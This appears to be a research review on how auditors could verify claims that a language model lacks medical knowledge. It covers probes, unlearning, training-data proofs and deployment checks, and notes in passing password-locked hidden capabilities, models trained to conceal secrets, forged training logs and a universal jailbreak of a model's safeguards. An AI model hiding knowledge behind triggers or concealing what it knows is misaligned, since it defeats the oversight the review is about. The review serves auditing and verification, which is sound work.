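Controls work best when researchers design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting their position. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, so that only position could help the probe predict them. The researchers compared the probes with the control by *AUROC*, the share of positive–negative pairs in which a probe scores the positive example higher (guessing gives 0.5). All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of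 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the target property or something else. A developer therefore cannot cite low selectivity as evidence that a model lacks medical knowledge.

### A guarantee against linear probes

The one mathematical guarantee in this area applies only to linear probes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for activations with labels such as "medical" and "other", no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The result covers all convex losses, including squared error and the logarithmic loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

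The main step of the proof shows that if the classes have the same average activation, a linear probe cannot beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation, so the probe has the same average score on every class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score, so the probe cannot do better than giving every input that score. Conversely, if the average activations differ, some linear probe will beat a constant guess.

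The method, also called LEACE, edits the activations to make the averages equal:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the activations less on average than any other linear edit that makes the class averages equal.

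An example with four points shows what the guarantee does not cover. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and produces each of four (x, y) pairs equally often.

| Activations (x, y) | Class | Product x·y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Medical | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | Medical | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Other | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | Other | −1 |

Both classes average (0, 0), so the theorem applies. If "medical" counts as 1 and "other" as −1, a linear probe b + ux + vy has an average squared error of

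1 + b² + u² + v²

The smallest possible value is 1, which the probe reaches only when b, u and v are all zero, so that its output does not depend on the activations. Yet multiplying x by y always gives the correct class.

A neural network can do that multiplication itself. For these points, |x + y| − |x − y| equals 2xy, and two standard neurons can compute each absolute value. The layers after the edit could therefore still use the distinction between medical and other text, even though no linear probe can detect it.

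The theorem also concerns loss rather than the number of correct answers. A probe that labels a point "medical" whenever x + y exceeds 1 gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two. So even the claim that no linear classifier can do better than chance would be too strong.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied LEACE on the activations of image models. They point out that LEACE is guaranteed to equalise the averages only on the data used to compute the edit. A fully trained linear probe will score exactly 0.5 on that data by construction, so this test provides no evidence about how well the edit works on other data.

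They also found that a distinction can disappear overall but remain within groups. In hospital chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE removed the overall difference between patients with and without a tube, the researchers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 percent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 percent of those without one, and that one activation takes these values:

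| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| No tube | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The overall averages are equal, yet within each diagnosis the activation is exactly 6 lower for patients with a tube. He and colleagues proved that when the diagnosis and the tube are associated, an edit that hides the tube from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis must also remove the linear signal for the diagnosis. Similarly, a developer who erased the difference between medical and other text across a whole corpus might leave that difference readable among biology texts, where it matters most.

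### Stronger probes find what weaker ones miss

A linear probe can miss information in practice as well as in theory. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* makes a theoretical argument about hidden information and also describes a search for suppressed answers in language models. For each layer of an unlearned model, the researchers trained a decoder, initially a copy of the model's output stage, to turn the layer's activations into words. They trained it on 80 percent of the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the rest.

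One question, based on news articles, was when Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish (2005). A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 and one unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000, but decoders applied to a layer near the end of each model produced 2005. The decoders also recovered substantial biology knowledge from a model treated with RMU, a method that had done well against linear probes when Li and colleagues introduced it.

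The decoders' false-positive rate is less clear. The researchers report no control task and no decoder scores for a model that had never seen the material. Their TOFU questions covered 20 of the invented authors, with 20 questions on each. A random split would put about 16 of each author's questions in the training set, and a decoder might learn enough from them about the author's country or genre to guess some of the remaining answers. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. The stag-party answer is harder to dismiss, but one example could be a lucky guess.

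The researchers also developed an unlearning method, PARS, that trains the model so that such decoders fail. Their results on TOFU do not support their claim of "perfect" forgetting. The score for answers that imply the correct one fell from 26.7 to 13.0, compared with 15.6 for the best existing method. When they sampled 64 answers per question, the leakage score was still 73.7, down from 84.3 in the original model. A decoder used in training is also a poor test afterwards, because the training may have made the content unreadable only to that decoder.

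Language models are too complicated for researchers to know exactly what remains after unlearning. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) therefore studies networks that compress 16 input features into four numbers and then rebuild the features from them. The researchers chose the features, so they could trace how each one affected the four numbers. They trained the networks to stop rebuilding one feature, B, while still rebuilding the other 15.

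The researchers first kept the compression stage fixed. The networks stopped reporting B, but restoring one number in the output stage, called a bias, raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. When they let the compression stage change too, B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped detect B. They then compared a linear probe with a more flexible one based on decision trees.

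| Probe | AUROC before suppression | AUROC after suppression with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Decision trees, with noise added to the activations | 0.915 | 0.502 |

An examiner with only the linear probe would have concluded that B was gone. The result with noise shows that the remaining signal was fragile, and it is debatable whether such a faint signal still counts as knowledge. But a developer who claims that content is absent is claiming that no method can recover it.

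The experiment also shows how easily an examiner could mistake more frequent reports of B for recovered knowledge. One intervention made the networks report B more often, but mainly when B was missing, so its AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. An examiner who had tested only inputs containing B might have thought the intervention worked. Similarly, someone who gets an unlearned model to name drug doses again should check that it gives the right dose for each drug.

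Samanta and colleagues show that a feature can disappear from the output, fail to return after a simple repair and look absent to a linear probe, even though a better probe still finds it. They do not claim that unlearning works the same way in large language models.

### A geometric sign of ignorance

Probes and decoders have to be trained on the content in question. A general sign that a model lacks knowledge would be more convenient, and Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, proposed one. They compared a model's activations on a question about a named subject with its activations on the same question with the name replaced:

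Δᵢ = h(question i) − h(question i with the name replaced)

For medicine, one question might be "What does metformin treat?", and the second version would replace "metformin" with an invented name. Subtraction should cancel most of what the two sentences share. The researchers expected the differences to point in similar directions when a model had learned the subject, and to scatter when it had not.

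They tested this on ten models, using 96 questions about Harry Potter, which the models had learned about, and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, which the models could not have learned about. They split each set into ten batches and measured how far apart the batches' average directions were, on a scale from 0 to 2. In every model, these directions were farther apart for the invented authors, by an average of 1.2.

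The difference is large and consistent, but ignorance may not explain all of it. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, whereas TOFU's invented authors are unrelated, so some of the scatter may come from the variety of subjects. Questions about many real authors would make a better comparison. Peleg and colleagues call the ideal test, a model trained from scratch without the subject, prohibitively expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would at least allow a test closer to it.

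The second experiment is more relevant to restricted models. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge with several attacks. In one case, gradient ascent reduced the overlap between a model's output and the correct answers to zero but left the geometry almost unchanged, as one would expect if it had only suppressed the answers.

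Across 44 or 45 models, however, the relationship between geometry and recovery was only moderate, and its direction depended on the attack. When the researchers put helpful examples in the prompt, models with more scatter showed less recovery (a correlation of −0.51), but this attack recovered almost nothing from any model, so the correlation reflects small differences. When they altered the activations directly, models with more scatter, by a related measure, showed more recovery (+0.48). A developer's report of high scatter as evidence that medicine was gone would therefore suggest resistance to the first attack but vulnerability to the second.

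### What a proof of absence would require

Every tool so far examines only part of a network. To prove that content is absent, researchers would have to explain everything the weights do, which they can do for some very small networks. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as one requiring inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be on. Researchers can see each clause in these networks directly as a pattern of large positive weights.

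Three methods made the networks stop recognising a chosen clause. The first was gradient ascent. The second, called a task vector, trained a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original. The third was distillation using only data without the clause. The clause's old and new weights were then compared by cosine distance, which is 0 if two patterns point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

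| Method | Distance from the old pattern | Networks that relearned the clause from other clauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% |

The old pattern was still almost perfectly visible after gradient ascent and the task vector. The networks had stopped responding to the clause, but many began to recognise it again after training on unrelated clauses, and their weights moved back along almost exactly the same path. Similarly, a developer might suppress a model's knowledge of insulin and then accidentally restore it by fine-tuning on cardiology.

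The distilled networks did not recover the clause within 60 passes through the data, even when the training data included it alongside the other clauses. But training on the forgotten clause alone restored it, usually after 17 passes, compared with seven for gradient ascent. Even a network with no visible trace of the content may therefore learn it quickly.

These networks are also small enough to test completely, since 16 on/off inputs give only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, cases. But exhaustive testing would show only that the clause does not affect a network's outputs. To show that the clause is absent, an examiner must read the weights and know every form in which they could store it. A large distance from the old pattern shows that the old version is gone, but does not by itself rule out a new one.

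For a language model, neither check is possible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and nobody can read billions of weights as a list of facts. The closest thing to an inventory comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Each d is a pattern, and each f is how strongly it appears, which is usually zero. If one pattern appears whenever a text mentions insulin and rarely otherwise, the model encodes something about insulin while processing the text. That does not show that its weights hold any fact about insulin, because the word alone might produce the pattern.

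The lack of a medical pattern would be even weaker evidence, and could not establish that the network lacks medical information. The sparse autoencoder may have trained on too little medical text to learn such a pattern, or the information may lie in the part of h that the sum leaves out. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* raises a similar objection to unlearning methods based on these patterns, because these methods assume that the unwanted information sits in a few identifiable places.

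### Traces of added training

Interpretability tools may be more useful for showing that a developer added a restriction than for showing that the restriction worked. Refusal training and most unlearning methods change a finished model using a narrow set of texts, and narrow training can leave traces that researchers can read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the researchers ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

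δⱼ = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)]

Here j is the position of the token. The ordinary text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any consistent change would have to come from the training itself. The researchers converted the differences into likely words, and also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing.

The results were often easy to interpret. One model had been fine-tuned on false facts about baking. When the researchers amplified the difference in its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method instead. Another model had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. "Cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten highest-ranked tokens for the difference in its activations.

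The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They gave an AI agent the results and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only send the models prompts, and was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

An examiner could look for the same kind of trace in a model that supposedly never encountered medicine. If the differences pointed to drugs and hospitals, the developer had probably fine-tuned the model on medical text or on refusals to answer medical questions. This would contradict a claim that the developer had relied on data filtering alone, though it would not prove that the pretraining data also contained medicine.

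None of the 33 models had been through unlearning, so this use of the method is still untested. Some unlearning methods might also barely change a model's activations on ordinary text. RMU's objective, for instance, penalises any change in activations on text outside the target subject, so an examiner would do better to compare activations on medical text. Shone and Dunlap found neurons that respond far more strongly to cybersecurity text after unlearning, which suggests that such a comparison could work.

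The method also requires the model from before fine-tuning. Outsiders can get this for some open-weight models, but only the developer could provide it for a closed model. A developer trying to hide a restriction could mix ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. This removed most of the trace in the researchers' tests, though it sometimes made the fine-tuning less effective. A lack of traces is therefore weak evidence that nobody added a restriction. It also can't show whether the developer filtered the original data, because filtering happens before there is a finished model to compare.

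### Asking the model about its own training

If a user asks a model why it cannot answer medical questions, the reply might be "I was prevented from learning medicine." That reply is easy to produce even if it is false, because a developer could fine-tune an ordinary model on a few hundred examples of the sentence or put it in the system prompt.

A model trained on filtered data has no obvious way to find out that the data was filtered, because filtering normally leaves no record in the remaining text. The model might give poor medical answers and describe itself as bad at medicine, but so might a model whose corpus happened to contain little medicine. It could give the correct explanation if its training data included an announcement of the filtering policy, but the examiner could then read the announcement directly.

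Models can sometimes describe effects of their training without being told about them, as the risk-seeking chat model did. But that model's training had given it a tendency that affected many of its answers, and describing an existing tendency is different from reporting which documents a developer deleted.

Self-reports can also omit real restrictions, as Rager and colleagues found when they asked the DeepSeek model for its forbidden topics. Six of the 33 models in the study of fine-tuning traces had been trained to keep a word secret while giving hints about it, so a developer can train a model to conceal something as well as to announce it.

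To use self-reports as evidence, researchers would have to compare models with known histories. They could put the same questions to models trained on filtered data, models put through unlearning, models trained to refuse and unrestricted models, then count how often each kind produced the claim that someone had prevented it from learning medicine. If the claim was rare among unrestricted models and common among restricted ones, it would be some evidence of restriction, at least for models trained in similar ways. Without such a comparison, an examiner can treat the claim only as a reason to investigate further, for example by requesting the model from before fine-tuning, or by training the model on half of a list of medical facts and testing it on the rest.

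## What an outside party could verify about a deployed model

The tests most likely to expose hidden medical knowledge require the model's weights, and sometimes an earlier version of them too. An outside auditor may have neither. Even if the auditor has both, the public service may run different weights. To verify that a deployed model was trained without medical text, the auditor would have to confirm that the training run used only a corpus free of such text, that this run produced the weights, and that the service uses those weights.

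### Searching the corpus

If the developer hands over the corpus, the auditor can search it. A common method, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, is to look for runs of 13 words that appear in both a training document and a text of interest, such as an exam question.

A search for matching runs of 13 words can miss text that has been reworded. The sentence "Metformin lowers blood sugar by reducing the amount of glucose that the liver releases" has 14 words, so it contains two such runs. Replacing "amount" with "quantity" changes both, and the search finds nothing. In a longer passage, changing every thirteenth word is enough to prevent a match, because every run then contains a changed word. The search also misses a German translation, which shares no runs with the original, and the question "What does metformin treat?", which is too short to contain one.

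For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) searched four public web corpora in this way for questions from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 percent of the questions had a match in any corpus. The highest rate was 11.25 percent, for a reading test called BoolQ. But they searched samples of at most one million documents per corpus. A sample of that size would cover about 0.25 percent of the roughly 410 million web documents that O'Brien and colleagues drew on.

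Finding benchmark text in the corpus also does not always show that the model saw the answers. BoolQ, for example, gives the model a passage with each question, and the corpus may contain only the passage.

Kim and colleagues' main result is a bigger problem for text searches. Models scored higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training corpus were closer to the benchmark's. This held even for three benchmarks where almost no items had a match in the corpora compared. A corpus can apparently help a model with a test without containing any of the test's sentences. The researchers have not yet tested how much this effect depends on exact wording, but they suggest studying this with paraphrases.

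A text search also requires the auditor to list the text to look for, which is possible for the questions in a benchmark but not for every sentence about medicine. To check for a whole subject, the auditor would need a classifier like the one that filtered the corpus, and it would make the same kinds of errors.

### What developers disclose

Most commercial developers do not share their training data, and they publish little about their filters. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it stated in the model card that it had reused GPT-4o's filters to screen the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. It did not give the classifier, the cut-off, the share of text removed or the share missed. O'Brien and colleagues published all of these for their own filter, so OpenAI could have done the same, although a detailed account could help someone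 find what the filter misses.

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed, user and synthetic data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies have to list the top 10 percent of domains. A medical journal's website on that list would refute a claim that the corpus contained no medicine. If no such website appeared, medical text could still have come from the other 90 percent of domains, or from a general site such as Wikipedia. The template also covers how the developer removed illegal content, but medical articles are legal, so a developer need not mention a medical filter.

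Cryptography could let a developer disclose more without publishing the data. The developer would first publish a *commitment*, a short code computed from the whole corpus that would no longer match if the corpus changed. It could then use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes audits in which the developer privately computes any function of the dataset and releases the result with such a proof. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents an agreed medical classifier flags. The count would be only as accurate as the classifier, and it would not show that the developer trained the model on the committed corpus.

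### Checking the training run

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call a solution to this second problem a proof of training data. In their protocol, the developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). The auditor then tests whether the transcript is genuine.

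One test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers the text it has just trained on. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

If the held-out texts have an average loss of 3.2 and a drug leaflet has a loss of 2.9, M is 0.3. In the experiments, M was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text, then declined. A developer that lists texts it never used will therefore fail the test, because M will not jump as expected for those texts.

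But a developer that falsely claims to have excluded medicine has trained on medical text and left it off the list. The auditor cannot measure M for undeclared texts. Choi and colleagues therefore also have the auditor retrain parts of the run from one checkpoint to the next and compare the resulting weights with the developer's. Small differences are normal, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, but larger ones suggest that the developer used other data.

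Researchers tested whether secretly added training data could be detected in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They divided its training into 18 segments and, in one of them, secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of the data, about 25 million tokens. The memory test did not detect the code. However, the weights had changed unusually far during that segment, and repeating the segment's training revealed the discrepancy.

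Without such a clue, the auditor has to choose segments at random. Retraining two of the 18 segments would catch added medical text about 76 percent of the time if the developer had put it in half of them, but only 11 percent of the time if it was in just one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. A modest amount may matter for medicine, since one of Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on PubMed text after only 100,000 tokens.

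A dishonest developer might also look for a second, innocent-looking dataset that would have produced the same weights. To prevent this, the protocol derives both the starting weights and the order of the data from a seed s:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short, unpredictable code. The d's are the training texts, r is a random number chosen by the developer, and ∘ joins the codes end to end. Changing one letter of one text changes the seed, which changes the order of all the texts, so an altered list would no longer match the order in which the model was trained.

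The memory and ordering tests take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues do not claim that their protocol is provably secure. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers of current assistants use heavily. It also requires the auditor to have confidential access to the data, the code and the weights.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records evidence during training. After every update, the system stores compact fingerprints of the weights and the data used. It also replays a random sample of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap training text on the scale that other researchers have found sufficient to corrupt a model. In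 the tests on several processors, it lengthened training by at most 19%.

The system replayed 1 percent of updates. Ignoring its other checks, the chance of catching undeclared text in k updates is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is 63 percent for an addition spread over 100 updates and 95 percent for 300, but only 1 percent for a single update. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, one update covered about 490,000 tokens, so 100,000 tokens of medicine would have fitted in a single update. The model would probably learn less from one update than Glarou and Jaggi's did from fine-tuning, but detection rates for large additions still do not apply to small ones.

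The developer's openness also affects what the record can establish. If the data and weights are both public, a verifier can check the whole declared corpus. If the weights are open but the data is private, Liu and Sharma's system can still certify that particular texts, such as the questions in a benchmark, were not in the training data, though a reworded copy would presumably go undetected. The system cannot certify anything about a model available only through an API. Its practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record.

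### Why the weights cannot reveal their history

An auditor who has only the finished weights cannot always work backwards to the training data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Training programs average the gradients from a batch of texts before each update, and different batches can have the same average.

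Suppose a model has one weight and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Batch | Gradients | Average | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin sentence and train sentence | 4 and 2 | 3 | −0.3 |
| Recipe and football report | 5 and 1 | 3 | −0.3 |

Two different batches of training data can move a model's weights to the same values, so an auditor can't tell from the weights which batch the developer used. Thudi and colleagues call deliberately substituting one such batch for another *forging*. A developer could take a genuine training log, replace every batch that contains a particular document with a substitute that doesn't, and present the altered log as proof that it never used the document. They conclude that an auditor can verify only how a model was trained, not a property of the resulting weights.

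Forging is harder in a real network because the averages have to agree for every weight at once. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps to measure how much hardware noise changes the result. Existing forging attacks produced errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger than this noise, so an auditor who recomputed the steps would notice them. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that finding an exact forgery made of valid training examples may be computationally infeasible. Recomputing the steps requires the log and the checkpoints, so an auditor who has only the final weights can't use this check.

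Forging is probably a greater threat to a claim that one document was excluded than to a claim that a whole subject was. The proof that forging eventually succeeds assumes very large batches and two datasets drawn from the same source. A corpus with one leaflet removed is close to that situation, particularly if the web contains other copies. *zkUnlearner* (2025) found that forging works very well when the remaining data includes an example with nearly the same gradient as the deleted one, and that choosing batches at random does not prevent it. A corpus without medicine is a different source from one with it, and imitating thousands of medical batches with recipes and football reports should be much harder. Nobody seems to have tested this on language models.

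The result does not apply to absence in the same way. If two training runs end in exactly the same weights, the two models give the same answers, contain the same information and are equally easy to train further. If only one run included the leaflet, exclusion holds for only one of the models, but either both contain the dose or neither does. Absence is a property of the weights, so an auditor can look for evidence of it without knowing how they were trained, although no available test is complete. The training history matters to a patient who wants a hospital to stop using her records, while a regulator worried about what a model can do should care more about absence.

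### Proofs about a model nobody else may see

*Zero-knowledge* proofs can cover a model as well as a corpus. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses any test texts, then proves the committed model's loss on those texts without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that were benchmarked took 131 seconds to prove.

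An auditor could choose recent medical articles and compare the deployed model's proven loss on them with that of a reference model. This is better than a self-reported score because the developer could not prepare for the articles or swap in another model. But the proof covers only how badly the model predicts medical text, and gradient ascent can produce a high loss while leaving the knowledge in the weights.

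Proving that the whole training run followed the declared procedure is much harder. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. It proposes a design with an estimated overhead of only 2 to 10 percent. The developer would commit to its data and starting weights in advance, a device controlled by the auditor would record traffic between the computers, and the auditor would demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. In principle, the developer could also prove that every batch had passed a stated content filter.

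Nobody has built this system. The researchers estimate that a usable prototype is about three years away, and the first version would not cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, a design several leading developers use. They write that there is currently no technical way to check claims about training, so regulators depend on what developers report. Liu and Sharma's later prototype can check such claims for small, open models, but not for large commercial ones.

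### Planted markers

Outsiders can sometimes test for a leak without the developer's help. A medical publisher could add a meaningless sentence with a random code, such as "The archive code is 4821", to its articles and later check whether a model favours that code over others. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) introduced a measure for this called *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

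The auditor ranks all possible codes by the probability the model gives them. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so a planted code has an exposure of 13.3 if it ranks first, about 10 if it ranks tenth, and 1 if it ranks in the middle. A model that had never seen the code would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it in the top ten, so an exposure of 10 is good evidence that the marked text, or something copied from it, was in the training data.

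Some benchmark developers mark their files with a *canary string*, a long random identifier that model developers can use to find and remove the files from training data. BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models, includes one. Users reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4 could repeat it. OpenAI had already disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data. Repeating the string does not by itself prove that a model trained on the test answers, because the string also appears on web pages that discuss it.

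If the model does not favour the marker, the auditor learns very little, because a model may train on a sentence once without memorising it. Suppose the model memorises one such marker in 20 and false alarms are negligible. An auditor who started with even odds that the article was in the corpus would still put the chance at 49 percent after finding no trace of the marker. A developer might also delete the canary string and keep the rest of the document, or block the string with a runtime filter. Measuring exposure requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

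### What a thousand failed attempts can establish

With access only to the service, an auditor can still ask medical questions and count the correct answers. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 questions at random from some large collection and the model answers none of them. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

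The auditor can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the model answers fewer than about 0.3 percent of such questions correctly. A rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 correct answers per million questions. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need to observe about three million failures in a row.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions test only ten facts, and a model that lacks those ten may know others. The questions also need free-form answers to limit lucky guesses.

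More importantly, the 0.3 percent limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way, and people who want to get around a restriction do not choose their prompts at random. A model might fail every ordinary medical question but answer all of them when the prompt begins with a particular password of 12 random letters. There are about 95 million billion such passwords, so random testing would almost certainly never find the right one. The limit would still be correct for randomly drawn questions, but it would not apply to someone who knew the password.

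Repeated sampling can miss knowledge even when no password hides it, as Gekhman and colleagues showed with probes. Expert testers who search for weaknesses come closer to the worst case than random questions do. When they find none, the result is harder to quantify, because nobody knows how likely they were to find a weakness that existed.

### From the weights to the running service

Even if an auditor could verify the corpus, the training run and the weights, the developer could still change the model before the public uses it. Fine-tuning on customer conversations, for example, could teach it excluded content such as medicine. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs that a fine-tuning run used data permitted by a stated policy, which would extend the earlier checks to this stage.

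Other changes leave the weights alone. A search tool can add a drug leaflet to the context, and a memory feature can add notes saved from a user's earlier conversations, so one user may get medical answers that another does not. An outside party who tested the model without these features would miss the added content.

The service might also run a different version of the model, as Perplexity's API did. Users of a website receive only text, so they can't check the model's weights against a published hash, as anyone can with a downloaded file. Some commercial services send different questions to different models, so a test may reach only one of them.

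A *proof of inference* would close this gap by showing that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest existing system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. An ordinary answer requires one pass per token, but newer systems described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) can prove a whole answer at once. The auditor would also have to see the complete input, including anything inserted by a search tool or memory feature. Otherwise, the proof could be valid even if the medical content came from a leaflet in the input.

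*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit research institute MIRI, proposes recording the network traffic of data centres and rerunning random samples of the work in an isolated facility. One aim is to check that a company runs only approved models. Like the proofs of training, this would require the company to accept outside equipment in its data centres.

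Even government testers may be unable to check the final product. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards meant to keep its more dangerous hacking abilities from ordinary users. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting around them. According to the policy newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked.

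Transformer accepts that the fix may well have been effective. But the public had only OpenAI's word for it, even though the institute had expert staff and access to the product before release. The institute was also checking whether the model withheld the content, the one claim that outsiders can test by using the service. Checking a claim about what the weights contain would have required more access, and checking one about the training data would have required even more.

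### The evidence each claim would need

A developer that says its model "cannot learn medicine" should specify which claim it is making and provide evidence that the claim holds for the exact version in use.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Who could gather it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The corpus, or proofs computed on a committed copy; the measured error rate of the medical filter; a record linking the corpus to the weights, with randomly chosen steps replayed; the same for any later training | Anyone, if the developer publishes the data and the record; otherwise an auditor with confidential access |
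| Absence | The weights, without runtime filters; scores close to those of a reference model; no recovery of untaught facts after fine-tuning on half of a list; several kinds of probe, each tested on models known to hold the content | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, but a reference model usually has to come from the developer |
| Silence | Random questions, with the resulting limit on the success rate; attacks by skilled testers; confirmation that they tested the deployed version with its tools and memory; new tests after each change | Any user in part; only the operator can confirm the version |
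| Resistance | A stated level of medical ability and a stated budget; repeated failures by independent teams using different attacks and good training text | Anyone with the weights; for a closed model, only those the developer allows to fine-tune it |
| Non-representation | Activations that do not vary with the medical content of the text in front of the model | Anyone with the weights could refute it, and a model that handles medical text sensibly already does |
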